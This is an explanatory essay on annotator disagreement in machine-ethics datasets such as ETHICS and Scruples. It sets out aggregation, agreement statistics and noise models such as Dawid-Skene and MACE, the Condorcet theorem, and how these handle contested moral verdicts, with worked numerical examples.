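# Annotator disagreement in machine-ethics datasets: error or legitimate variation

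## What are annotators asked to judge, and in what ways can they disagree?

A machine-ethics dataset pairs situations with people's moral verdicts on them. Researchers use such datasets to train AI systems to make moral judgments, or to test the judgments existing systems make. Well-known examples are ETHICS, a benchmark of short written scenarios; Scruples, which draws on an internet forum; the Commonsense Norm Bank, the training data of a model called Delphi; and the Moral Machine, a website that presented visitors with dilemmas about self-driving cars.

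Annotators often give different verdicts on the same situation, and whoever builds the dataset has to decide how to treat the disagreement. There is good reason to remove it if it is error, but if it reflects real differences in moral outlook, removing it discards part of what the researchers set out to record. The decision affects both what a model learns and which of its answers count as correct.

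### How a dataset is made

Most of the annotation procedure comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Basile (2020), in *It's the End of the Gold Standard as we Know it*, lists four components: a set of instances, a phenomenon with guidelines describing it, a scheme of permitted answers, and a group of annotators. In a moral dataset, an instance, or item, is one scenario, action or choice. An annotator is anyone whose verdict on an item goes into the dataset, whether a paid worker, a forum user or a website visitor. The scheme can have as few as two answers, such as "wrong" and "not wrong".

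Several annotators usually judge each item, but researchers usually want a single verdict, called a hard label. Aggregation is any rule for getting that label from the annotators' verdicts. Majority vote is the most common, and Basile also describes teams that discuss every split item or bring in an extra annotator. Researchers who prefer to keep the split can instead record a soft label, which is the share of annotators who gave each verdict. Whether hard or soft, the labels are called the ground truth, and researchers train the model to match them and score it against them. Despite the name, researchers may not have checked the labels against anything beyond the annotators' answers.

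The researchers then divide the items into training, development and test sets. For *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) put 27,766 of their 32,766 forum stories in the training set and 2,500 in each of the other two. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs move closer to the labels. Researchers use the development set to choose between versions of the model. They then calculate the published score on the test set, which they have not used in either step. With hard labels, that score is often accuracy, the share of test items on which the model's answer equals the label.

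### Paid workers and forum users

Amazon Mechanical Turk is an online marketplace where researchers pay workers to complete small tasks. It supplies many annotators at low cost, but Basile notes that researchers have less control over who those annotators are, and that workers typically judge different items and different numbers of them. Some researchers screen workers first. For a companion set of 10,000 pairs of actions, Lourie and colleagues had five workers per pair say which action was less ethical, and they vetted the workers with a program that estimates reliability from agreement with other workers. This kind of screening can exclude people with unusual but settled moral views, because they may disagree with other workers about as often as someone who clicks at random.

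The other large source is r/AmItheAsshole, a forum on the website Reddit. Marc Beaulac, a photographer, started it in 2013 to find out whether he had been in the wrong in an argument with female colleagues about the office temperature. It had 24.5 million members by August 2026, and Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, give its traffic as 2.8 million visitors a week. Users describe a conflict from their own lives and ask whether they were at fault. Readers answer in comments, with one of these codes:

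| Code | Stands for | Who is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the asshole | The person who posted |
| NTA | Not the asshole | The other party |
| ESH | Everyone sucks here | Everyone involved |
| NAH | No assholes here | Nobody |
| INFO | Not enough info | Impossible to say yet |

*Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (Goglia, Vega and Gandelli, 2025) describes the forum's voting rules. A comment should contain one code. Readers upvote comments whose code they think is correct, and after 18 hours the forum's software adds up the upvotes for each code and tags the post with the winner. According to WHYY's *What's fueling the rise of AITA*, a broadcaster's account of the forum, the single comment with the most votes decides the verdict. The two rules can give different verdicts, because the top comment may have one code while many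 less popular comments with another code have more upvotes in total. Instead of using the tag, Lourie and colleagues counted the direct replies that expressed each verdict. Many replies express no verdict; about half of the comments in the threads that Goglia and colleagues collected had no code.

Forum users, unlike most paid workers, can read one another's answers before giving their own. Chen and colleagues tested how much this might matter by having 2,159 people judge dilemmas from the forum twice. Between the two judgments, some participants saw how the forum had split. They changed their verdict or lost confidence in 15.9% of cases, compared with 5.3% in a control group that saw nothing about other people's views. Forum verdict counts may therefore partly reflect users' reactions to earlier verdicts.

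### Ten people and a wedding

Suppose ten annotators read this item and judge whether Dana was wrong: "Dana had promised to come to her friend Priya's wedding. She stayed at home that day to prepare for a job interview." Six answer "wrong" and four answer "not wrong".

Under majority vote, the hard label is "wrong", the same as if all ten annotators had agreed. The soft label is 0.6 "wrong" and 0.4 "not wrong". Neither label records which annotator gave which answer.

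The choice between a hard and a soft label changes which output scores best. A model typically outputs a probability *q* that the answer is "wrong", and a common penalty is cross-entropy. Against the hard label, the penalty is −ln *q*, which is smallest when *q* is 1. Against the soft label, it is −(0.6 ln *q* + 0.4 ln(1 − *q*)), which is smallest when *q* is 0.6. A model that outputs 0.99 gets a penalty of about 0.01 under the hard label and 1.85 under the soft one. For a model that outputs 0.6, the penalties are about 0.51 and 0.67.

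The choice of answers available to annotators also affects the label. Suppose Dana posts her story on the forum. Of the six people who blame her, three answer YTA and three answer ESH, because they think Priya behaved badly as well. The other four answer NTA. Lourie and colleagues take the highest-scoring code as the hard label, which here would be NTA, in Dana's favour. Chen and colleagues merge YTA with ESH, and NTA with NAH, before they count, so the same ten answers would give a majority that finds Dana at fault.

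The forum's totals suggest that aggregation can hide a lot of disagreement. In the development set of Lourie and colleagues, 54.4% of individual verdicts blamed the other party and 29.8% blamed the person posting. In *amitheasshole flairs*, a later tally of the forum's final verdicts from November 2022 to early April 2023, 72% blamed the other party (NTA) and 16% the person posting (YTA). The comparison is loose because the periods differ, but one would expect this pattern when final verdicts leave out the minority in each thread.

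### Five ways to get six against four

The figures 6 and 4 give no clue to how they came about. At least five histories fit them.

One cause of disagreement is a careless click. If five annotators think Dana was wrong and five think she was not, but one of the second group clicks the wrong button, the recorded vote is six to four against Dana instead of a tie.

Annotators can also disagree because some of them misread a sentence. For example, four annotators might miss the words "had promised" and think Dana had declined the invitation. If they reread it, all four would change their answers, and the item would be unanimous.

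Annotators can also disagree because they imagine different facts. The item doesn't say whether Dana told Priya beforehand or how badly she needed the job. Six annotators imagine that Dana didn't show up and didn't call. Four imagine that she called the week before and had been out of work for a year.

The annotators may instead imagine the same facts but weigh them differently. In that case, all ten accept that loyalty to a friend counts and that Dana may look after her own interests, but six put loyalty first.

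The ten annotators might instead come from two communities. In one, missing a wedding after promising to attend insults the family. In the other, people treat such a promise as a statement of intent that a guest may revise. Each annotator correctly applies the norms of their own community.

The careless click and the misread sentence are annotation errors, meaning verdicts that the annotator would withdraw on noticing a slip, a misreading or a misunderstood instruction. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which studies a task about sentence meaning rather than morality, uses a similar criterion, counting a label as an error when the people who gave it later reject their own explanations for it. Applying such a criterion to a whole dataset is a separate problem. Correcting the misread sentence makes the annotators unanimous, but correcting the careless click splits them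 evenly, so correcting errors does not always increase agreement.

A moral error, by contrast, is a considered verdict that is false, if moral verdicts can be true or false. Suppose Dana was wrong to break her promise. Then the four annotators who put her interests first are in moral error, even though they read every word and chose the answer they intended, and rereading might not change their minds. The other six could equally be the ones who are mistaken.

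Whether moral errors exist, and of what kind, depends on one's view of morality. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. Moral relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to a person's or group's standards. A relativist can accept the verdicts of both of the two communities, but would still find error in an annotator who misapplied her own group's standards. A realist may hold that one community is mistaken about promises, but could also say that both are right, because local custom affects what a guest has promised.

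Label variation is the difference between verdicts that remains once annotation errors are removed. The term leaves open whether either side is right. Published usage varies. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, reserve "human label variation" for legitimate disagreement, whereas *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) applies "label variation" to every observed difference, including mistakes. The neutral sense is safer for moral data because people are arguing about whether the disagreement is legitimate.

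The case of the imagined facts does not fit neatly into this scheme. It counts as label variation because nobody misread anything, yet the ten may have no moral disagreement, since they are judging different versions of Dana. They had to guess because they had only two buttons and could not answer INFO, as they could have on the forum. If the instructions had told them to assume nothing beyond the text, their guesses would have been annotation errors.

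Labels can also vary in a way that none of the five histories captures. *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing* (Basile, Cabitza and colleagues, 2021) includes the chance variability of human judgment, which shifts with context, among the reasons labels differ. An annotator who finds Dana's case close might answer "wrong" on Tuesday and "not wrong" on Thursday without having made a slip on either day that they could correct.

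### Three questions behind one button

An annotator can take "Was Dana wrong?" as a question about what they themselves think, what most people would think, or what is right. Tom, one of the four annotators, sincerely believes that Dana did nothing wrong and clicks "not wrong".

If the researchers wanted to know what Tom thinks, his answer is correct even though he was outvoted. If they wanted to know what most people would think, and the ten annotators are typical, his answer is a mistake about public opinion. He should have clicked "wrong", and could have done so without changing his mind about Dana. If all ten understood that question and judged the public well, they would vote 10 to 0, with the same private opinions that produced the 6 to 4 split. If the researchers wanted to know what is right, Tom's correctness depends on whether Dana in fact did something wrong, which neither his sincerity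 nor the vote count settles. If Dana did nothing wrong, Tom is correct and the six are in moral error.

In practice, the question put to annotators is often unclear, or differs from the one the model is trained to answer. The forum's rule that readers should upvote the code they think correct sounds like a request for what is right, though readers may well treat it as a request for their own opinion. Lourie and colleagues train their model instead to predict whom a given community would consider in the wrong. They place the work in descriptive ethics, the study of the moral judgments people make, and contrast it with prescriptive ethics, which concerns theories of how people ought to behave. Answers to one question can legitimately serve as data for another, but an output of "wrong" from such a model is a prediction about a community, and a user who takes it as moral advice is using it to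 answer a question the model was not trained on.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually summarise disagreement across a dataset in one number. The simplest is the share of items on which annotators agree, but some of that agreement would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two annotators, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each annotator answered at random while keeping their usual proportion of each verdict. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0.

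In a hypothetical example, Ann and Ben judge ten items. Both answer "wrong" on six and "not wrong" on two, and they differ on the other two, once in each direction. They agree 80% of the time. Each answers "wrong" on seven of the ten items, so their expected agreement by chance is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), about 0.52. If they instead both answer "wrong" on eight items and differ on two, again once in each direction, they still agree 80% of the time. But each now answers "wrong" on nine of the ten items, so expected agreement by chance rises to 82% and kappa falls to −0.11. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any number of annotators. Krippendorff's alpha does too, and it also handles missing data, which makes it useful when each worker has judged only some of the items.

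Other measures describe a single item and help to identify contested items, where annotators split substantially. Chen and colleagues use the minority's share of the verdicts, which ranges from 0 to 0.5 and would be 0.4 for the wedding. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), which keeps the full spread of verdicts on 22,451 forum posts, scores consensus from 0.5 to 1, and the wedding would get 0.6. Although six of the ten annotators gave the same verdict on the wedding, fewer than half of the possible pairs of annotators agreed (21 of 45).

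These numbers are the same whichever of the five histories produced the verdicts. Basile points out that agreement statistics on subjective tasks mix the difficulty of the task with divergence of opinion. A low value also doesn't show that there is no fact to find. Basile and colleagues cite kappas of 0.25 for grading ovarian cancer slides and 0.29 for detecting ischaemia, a shortage of blood supply, from recordings of brain activity, yet whether a patient has ischaemia doesn't depend on the readers' judgements. High agreement doesn't prove correctness either, since annotators who share a prejudice will agree closely.

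## What does it mean to treat a moral verdict as a noisy reading of a fact?

When two doctors disagree about whether a patient has ischaemia, at least one of them is mistaken, and it makes sense to ask which answer is more probable given both readings. A noise model is a statistical model that applies the same reasoning to a whole dataset. It assumes that every item has one correct label, which nobody observes directly, and that each annotator's verdict is an imperfect reading of that label. In the wedding example, the model assumes that Dana either was or wasn't wrong, and it treats each of the ten verdicts as evidence for one answer or the other.

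One person's guess at the number of marbles in a jar may be far off, but the average of many guesses can come close because high and low guesses cancel out. A moral realist could argue that averaging many people's moral judgments approaches the moral truth in the same way. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the paper that introduced Delphi, describes this argument but takes no position on whether it is right. Moral mistakes won't cancel out, however, if annotators share a prejudice.

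### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the first theorem about when a majority is likely to be right. In the modern version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability of being correct, which is above one half. The voters are also independent, so learning that one is correct doesn't change the probability that another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is correct rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

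With five annotators, at least three must be correct, so the probability is:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

If five annotators judge independently and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, which is worse than asking one person. Adding more annotators then lowers accuracy further, and with 101 of them the majority is right about 2% of the time.

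Independence is hard to get even when annotators never see one another's answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, concepts and circumstances as common causes that make voters right or wrong together. Annotators in a moral dataset read the same short text and often share a language and an upbringing. Forum users are even less independent because they can see earlier verdicts.

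Items that mislead most annotators can make a majority vote much less accurate. Suppose each annotator is right 90% of the time on seven out of every eight items, but only 10% of the time on the eighth, which is misleading. Each annotator is then right 80% of the time on average. A majority of five is right about 87% of the time, compared with 94% if each annotator had an 80% chance of being right on every item. Adding more annotators can't raise the majority's accuracy above 87.5%, because a large group gets almost every misleading item wrong.

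For moral questions, the misleading items may well be the important ones. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to the Delphi paper, objects that averaged judgments often reflect the majority view or the status quo, which may be wrong. It cites the abolition of slavery as a change that required disagreement. In a society where most people thought slavery permissible, recruiting more annotators would only have increased confidence in the wrong answer.

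The theorem also requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a shared social standard that existed before the vote would be enough, so the answer need not be a moral truth of the kind realists believe in. If "wrong" means "against the promise-keeping norms of Dana's community", the ten annotators can be right or wrong about it, and people who know those norms are probably right more often than not.

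### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Majority vote gives every annotator the same weight. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any of the correct answers. In their data, five anaesthetists read forms describing 45 patients and rated each patient's fitness for a general anaesthetic on a four-point scale.

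In their model, each item has a hidden true label, and each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table giving the probability of each answer for each true label. Suppose Eva is strict and answers "wrong" for 90% of the items that are truly wrong and 30% of those that aren't. Omar is more lenient and does so for 60% and 5%. The model also assumes that once the true label is fixed, Eva's answer gives no further information about Omar's.

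If researchers knew the matrices, they could work out the labels. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) gives a formula that amounts to multiplying each possible label's overall frequency by the probability of every annotator's answer under that label, then choosing the label with the largest product. Suppose half of all items are truly wrong, and Omar answers "wrong" about Dana while Eva answers "not wrong". The product for "wrong" is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.03, and for "not wrong" it is 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.0175, so the probability that Dana was wrong is 63%. Omar's verdict counts for more because he rarely answers "wrong" when the true label is "not wrong".

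If researchers knew the labels instead, they could work out the matrices by counting. Since they know neither, Dawid and Skene alternated between the two, using a procedure called expectation-maximisation (EM):

1. Give every item provisional label probabilities, for example its vote shares. The wedding starts at 0.6 "wrong" and 0.4 "not wrong".
2. Estimate each annotator's confusion matrix as if those probabilities were right. The wedding counts as six tenths of a "wrong" item and four tenths of a "not wrong" item.
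3. Use the new matrices to recalculate the label probabilities of every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Annotators who agree with the provisional labels gain weight in the next round, which pulls the labels further towards their answers. The result can look more certain than it should. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004), in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data*, reanalysed the anaesthetists' ratings. One patient had received four ratings of 3 and three ratings of 4 (one anaesthetist had rated everyone three times). Dawid and Skene's method put the probability of category 4 at 1.00. Swartz and colleagues added assumptions about how often raters err. One set of assumptions gave category 3 a probability of 0.96, and another gave it 0.60.

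Under the confusion matrix, a moral dissenter's answer can count as evidence for the view she rejects. Suppose Nora answers "not wrong" to 80% of the items whose hidden label is "wrong", and "wrong" to 80% of the rest. Her answer of "not wrong" about Dana then multiplies the odds that Dana *was* wrong by four. This is sensible for a doctor who has the scale upside down, and Swartz and colleagues suggest swapping such a rater's categories if, for instance, a comparison with a trusted test has exposed the problem. Nora, though, answers as she does because she has a considered objection to most people's moral views.

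### MACE

*Learning Whom to Trust with MACE* (Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2013) deals with a different kind of annotator, the paid worker who clicks quickly to earn more. Its model assumes that on each item an annotator either tries, and always gives the correct label, or "spams", and answers from a fixed habit, such as choosing the first option, regardless of the item. The program estimates how often each annotator tries and what her habit is when she doesn't. For a task with four possible answers, this takes four numbers per annotator, compared with twelve for a confusion matrix.

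The same person can look quite different in the two models. In Dawid and Skene's model, Eva is a strict judge. MACE can reproduce her figures exactly if she tries on 60% of items and clicks "wrong" three times out of four on the rest. Under MACE, Nora would be someone who never tries. Tom sincerely thought Dana did nothing wrong, but if the hidden label for that item is "wrong", he must have been spamming, because the model has no other source of incorrect answers.

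MACE worked well on the tasks Hovy and colleagues tested it on. They used three sets of Mechanical Turk answers to questions about language, such as whether one sentence follows from another, that experts had also labeled. MACE matched the experts on 93% of items in one set and 94% in another, compared with 90% and 93% for majority vote, and both methods matched them on 99% in the third. MACE's estimates of how often annotators tried had a correlation of about 0.9 with their actual accuracy, compared with 0.73 to 0.81 for raw agreement with other annotators.

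This is good evidence that MACE can find careless workers, and Lourie and colleagues used it to vet their paid workers. But Hovy and colleagues could measure its accuracy only because experts had labelled the same items, and there is no expert answer key for whether Dana was wrong. Hovy and colleagues also warn against using agreement as the measure of success, because removing the annotator who agrees least with the others always raises agreement, even if that person's work is good. The removals could continue until only one annotator was left.

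### One hundred annotators who split 60 to 40

Suppose 100 annotators judge the wedding, and 60 answer "wrong" and 40 "not wrong". Researchers assume that each annotator is independently right 80% of the time and that the two labels are equally likely beforehand. Each "wrong" verdict multiplies the odds that Dana was wrong by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each "not wrong" verdict divides them by 4. The 40 "not wrong" verdicts cancel 40 of the "wrong" verdicts, leaving 20, so the odds that Dana was wrong are 4²⁰ to 1, or about 1.1 trillion to 1.

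This looks like near-certainty about an item on which two in five people disagreed, so something has gone wrong. If annotators are right 80% of the time, about 80 of the 100 should be on the correct side. The probability that 60 or fewer are is about 3.6 in a million, so a dataset of 30,000 items should contain about 0.1 splits that even. Finding a dozen would be enough to reject the model.

The trillion-to-one odds compare only two explanations of the vote. Either Dana was wrong and 40 people erred, which has a probability of 2.3 in a million, or she wasn't and 60 people erred, which has a probability of about 2 in a billion billion. Both are poor explanations because both probabilities are so low. The calculation leaves out all others, such as that the annotators imagined different facts, that they came from two communities, or that the item was much harder than usual.

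Some noise models allow for hard items. Dawid and Skene's does not, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out, and Hovy and colleagues left difficulty out of MACE to keep it simple. If annotators are right only 60% of the time on this item, the probability that exactly 60 are right is about 8%, so allowing for difficulty makes the split unsurprising. The same split is equally probable if Dana did nothing wrong and annotators are right only 40% of the time. The vote therefore supports the majority only if one already assumes that most people get hard moral questions right.

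### Consensus and truth can produce the same data

Such ambiguity also affects whole datasets. Suppose three annotators judge thousands of items, half of which are in fact morally wrong. The first two agree with each other 82% of the time, and each agrees with the third 66% of the time. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so annotators with accuracies *p* and *q* agree with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Accuracies of 90%, 90% and 70% produce exactly these agreement rates, but so do accuracies of 10%, 10% and 30% with every hidden label reversed.

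Statisticians call a model unidentifiable when different values of its unknowns give the data the same probability, so that no amount of data can distinguish between them. Swartz and colleagues show that swapping the hidden categories in a model of misclassification always leaves this probability unchanged. They resolve this by adding a constraint from outside the data, for example that a rater is more likely to choose the correct category than any particular wrong one. That is a reasonable assumption for trained anaesthetists, but for contested moral questions it assumes an answer to the question being studied, whether most people are right.

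There are other gaps besides reversed labels. If each item has one verdict and 60% of the verdicts are "wrong", it could be that 60% of the items are wrong and annotators never err, or equally that every item is wrong and annotators notice only 60% of the time. Several verdicts per item help separate these cases, but moral datasets often have few, and each worker sees only a small part of the dataset. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) notes that Dawid and Skene's original work left open whether their model is identifiable, particularly when many answers are missing. Later researchers have found methods that recover the confusion matrices under certain conditions.

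Even a perfect recovery of the labels would not settle whether they are morally correct. These methods find the division of items into two groups that best explains how much annotators agree. Suppose that annotators all learned the same convention about promises and apply it with occasional slips. The method will recover the convention and correctly identify the people who slip most. If the convention is morally mistaken, the verdicts, estimated labels and estimated reliabilities will be the same as if it were correct. A doctor can compare recovered diagnostic labels with a later biopsy, but for moral labels the obvious comparison is with more people's verdicts.

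As a partial check, researchers can include a few items on which almost everyone agrees, such as torturing someone for fun, and see who answers them oddly. Hovy and colleagues found that supplying known answers for some items improved MACE's accuracy on their language tasks. In a moral dataset, such items could expose people who click at random. They are little help in deciding whether the six or the four were right about Dana, since someone can condemn torture and still take either side on the wedding.

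### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

One way to address this problem is to ask annotators for more than their verdicts. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people to give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, even if only a minority gave it.

Their example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people answer yes because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% of people would answer yes if Philadelphia weren't the capital, and 90% if it were. People know these percentages but not which situation they are in, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will answer yes. Because Philadelphia isn't the capital, the actual share is 60%, and the correct answer, "no",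 is more popular than predicted. Those who know about Harrisburg tend to realise that many others don't, while those who answer yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them.

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items covering state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote. The reduction was largest for state capitals (48%) and smaller for general knowledge (14%). On the items for which they had recorded people's confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than weighting votes by confidence. The results show that a crowd's answers can contain enough information to correct the majority, which one would not expect from Condorcet's theorem or a simple vote count.

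Every question in these tests had an answer the researchers could check. Prelec and colleagues write that the method can also handle claims nobody can verify, for example in law or history, but they didn't test it on moral questions. They acknowledge that its results are limited by the evidence and competence of the people answering.

Applying the method to morality also requires a link between the moral truth and what people say. In the Philadelphia example, fewer people answer yes when the true answer is no. It is less clear that fewer people would have blamed Dana if she had done nothing wrong. Suppose the 60 annotators who blame her predict on average that 80% will do so, and the 40 who don't predict 65%. The average prediction is 74% but the actual share is 60%, so "not wrong" wins. The 40 may have noticed something the others missed, or they may belong to a subculture whose members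 know that their attitude to promises is unusual, while everyone else overestimates how common their own attitude is. The second explanation would produce the same figures even if the subculture were mistaken.

Chen and colleagues found that people respond both to how divided a group is and to which side seems more certain. They caution against treating either popularity or certainty as a sign of moral correctness.

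### Removing noise from moral labels

Researchers have nonetheless applied noise models and related methods to moral data. *Noise Audits Improve Moral Foundation Classification* (Mokhberian, Hopp and colleagues, 2022) is an early example. It used texts labelled according to moral foundations theory, which groups moral concerns into five pairs: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. Annotators judged which of these concerns a text expresses, rather than whether someone acted wrongly. There is arguably more of a fact about what a text expresses than there is in Dana's case, since a writer usually means something in particular.

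The best known of their three datasets, the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, contains 35,000 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter, the 2016 US presidential election and #MeToo. Several trained annotators read each tweet and ticked every label they thought applied, choosing from the ten concerns and "non-moral". The other two datasets consist of news articles and Reddit comments.

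Mokhberian and colleagues tried two filters. The first removes whole items on which the labels are most spread out, as measured by entropy:

*H* = −Σ *P*(*l*) ln *P*(*l*)

Here *P*(*l*) is label *l*'s share of all the labels that annotators gave the text. Entropy is 0 when everyone chooses the same single label. One tweet described how Freddie Gray, an unarmed man, died after police beat him. It received two votes each for harm, cheating, betrayal and non-moral, and one each for authority and subversion. Its entropy is therefore 1.75, close to the maximum of 1.79 for six labels. Mokhberian and colleagues note that this tweet contains several moral themes. Annotators who all ticked both harm and cheating would agree completely, but the tweet's entropy would be 0.69, the same as if half had ticked only harm and half only cheating.

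The second filter removes single judgments and keeps the rest of the item. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. For each judgment, *a* is the text's average distance from other texts with the same label, and *b* is its average distance from texts with the nearest different label. The silhouette coefficient is:

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

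If an annotator labels a tweet "loyalty" but it is 0.9 away from other loyalty tweets and 0.6 away from authority tweets, the coefficient is (0.6 − 0.9)/0.9, or −0.33. A low value means that the annotator chose a different label from the ones annotators gave to similar texts. The judgments with the lowest values are removed first.

After filtering, Mokhberian and colleagues trained a model to predict the majority label. Removing low-silhouette judgments improved its accuracy and its F1 score, which balances missed labels against false ones, on all three datasets. Removing high-entropy items helped on the Twitter corpus and slightly on Reddit comments, but not on news. They attribute the failure on news to how the dataset was made. Each annotator looked for only one assigned concern, so a passage that one person highlighted got an entropy of 0 even if the highlight was a mistake. Removing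 the same share of data at random didn't improve the scores on any dataset. The paper plots the gains as curves but doesn't state their size.

These gains don't show that the removed labels were wrong, because the data were filtered before being split into training and test sets. The filtering therefore made the test easier too. Suppose 30% of the items are contested, and a model gets 60% of those right and 90% of the clear ones, for an overall accuracy of 81%. Removing the contested items raises its accuracy to 90%, though the model hasn't changed. The comparison with random removal doesn't rule this out, since random removal leaves the same proportion of contested items in the test.

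As further evidence that filtering removed mistakes, Mokhberian and colleagues report that their model gave higher probabilities to the labels afterwards. Earlier research had found that when a model gives a label a low probability throughout training, the label is often a mistake. But a model will also give low probabilities to majority labels on items where people with different outlooks disagree. One of their examples of a high-entropy item is a tweet welcoming the arrest of six officers over Gray's death. The entropy filter would tend to remove it, though they say its labels depend on whether the annotator supports the police. They acknowledge that the filters could remove the judgments of particular demographic groups, and suggest giving priority to data from minorities. They didn't ask any annotators whether they would withdraw the labels that the filters removed.

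*Quantifying Annotator Reliability in Moral Classification of Texts*, a conference abstract by Ren from late 2025, is closer to Dawid and Skene's method. Ren criticises majority voting for treating annotators as equally reliable and independent, and adds layers for annotators and topics to BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification. One version estimates each annotator's bias towards particular moral labels, and the other estimates each annotator's full confusion matrix relative to a hidden ground truth.

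Including topics is an improvement, because someone may label tweets about a hurricane carefully and tweets about an election carelessly. But it also makes the estimates harder to interpret. An annotator who supports the police might differ from others only on tweets about protests, and the model could record this as unreliability on that topic. The abstract reports no results and mentions no check of the hidden labels against evidence other than the annotations. Without such a check, a confusion matrix shows only how an annotator differs from the labels that best explain everyone's answers, and an annotator with unusual politics can differ from those labels as much as an inattentive one.

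## How did ETHICS remove disagreement, and what did that leave?

Mokhberian and colleagues filtered existing datasets. Researchers can also keep disagreement out while building a dataset, as Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) did in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Their dataset, ETHICS, has more than 130,000 examples and tests whether language models can predict moral judgments that most people share.

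ETHICS tests models on five tasks. The justice task is to judge whether someone has a reasonable ground for treating a person differently or for claiming to deserve something. The deontology task is about duties, for example whether "the dog was walked 30 minutes ago" is a reasonable excuse for refusing to walk it. The virtue task is to decide whether a character trait fits a scenario, and the utilitarianism task is to decide which of two situations is more pleasant. The commonsense morality task is to judge whether a narrator clearly should not have done what they describe. It has about 10,000 short items and 11,000 long ones, which come from r/AmItheAsshole. Paid workers on Mechanical Turk wrote and first labeled nearly all the other items.

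Hendrycks and colleagues removed much of the disagreement before anyone checked those labels. They state that the examples are not ambiguous moral dilemmas. They avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed forum posts that were highly political or sexual. They also assume ordinary circumstances, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have a good reason. This assumption prevents disagreement caused by annotators imagining different facts, at least if they share an idea of what is ordinary.

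The wording of the questions also reduced disagreement. Workers who wrote utilitarianism items were asked to rank situations as a typical person from the US would, regardless of their own tastes. People with different opinions can agree on such a question, just as the ten annotators could vote 10 to 0 on what most people think of Dana.

The commonsense task has two labels, "clearly wrong" and "not clearly wrong". Someone who blames Dana for missing the wedding might still accept that she wasn't *clearly* wrong, so all ten annotators could choose the second label because her case is arguable. Later users sometimes read that label as approval. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), which tests the models that score a chatbot's answers during training, treats items with that label as morally acceptable actions that those models should prefer.

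### What the filters let through

After workers wrote the items, other workers relabelled them, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept only those with enough agreement. The rules differed by task. The last two columns below show the calculated chance that an item enters the dataset with a particular label if 60% or 80% of people would choose that label, assuming independent verdicts.

| Items | Rule for keeping an item | 60% would agree | 80% would agree |
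|---|---|---|---|
| Justice, deontology, short commonsense | At least 4 of 5 relabellers agree | 34% | 74% |
| Virtue | All 3 relabellers agree | 22% | 51% |
| Utilitarianism (one pair) | A majority of 7 relabellers agree | 71% | 97% |
| Forum posts | At least 95% of 100 or more votes agree | Almost 0% | 0.002% |

For the first row, suppose a share *p* of the population would answer "wrong". The chance that at least four of five relabellers do so is:

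5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The first term is the probability that exactly one of the five relabellers dissents, and the second is the probability that none does. Their sum is about 0.19 when *p* is 0.5, 0.34 when it is 0.6 and 0.74 when it is 0.8.

If the wedding case went through this filter and 60% of people blamed Dana, it would have a 34% chance of entering the dataset as "wrong" and a 9% chance of entering as "not wrong", assuming four relabellers had to agree on either answer. In both cases it would look the same as an item everyone agrees on, such as "I kicked my dog". The filter would also drop about a quarter of the actions that 80% of people condemn, and 8% of those that 90% condemn.

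The cause is the small number of relabellers. With twenty of them and the same 80% threshold, the wedding example would pass the filter about 5% of the time. With five, the filter reduces the share of contested items but doesn't eliminate them. If workers write 1,000 items, of which 800 have 95% agreement in the population and 200 have 60%, the filter keeps about 782 of the first group and 85 of the second. Contested items then fall from 20% of the dataset to about 10%.

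Nobody can check how close this is to what happened. The raw data was not saved, according to the datasheet for ETHICS (a standard questionnaire about how a dataset was made), and the released labels don't distinguish a 4–1 vote from a 5–0 vote.

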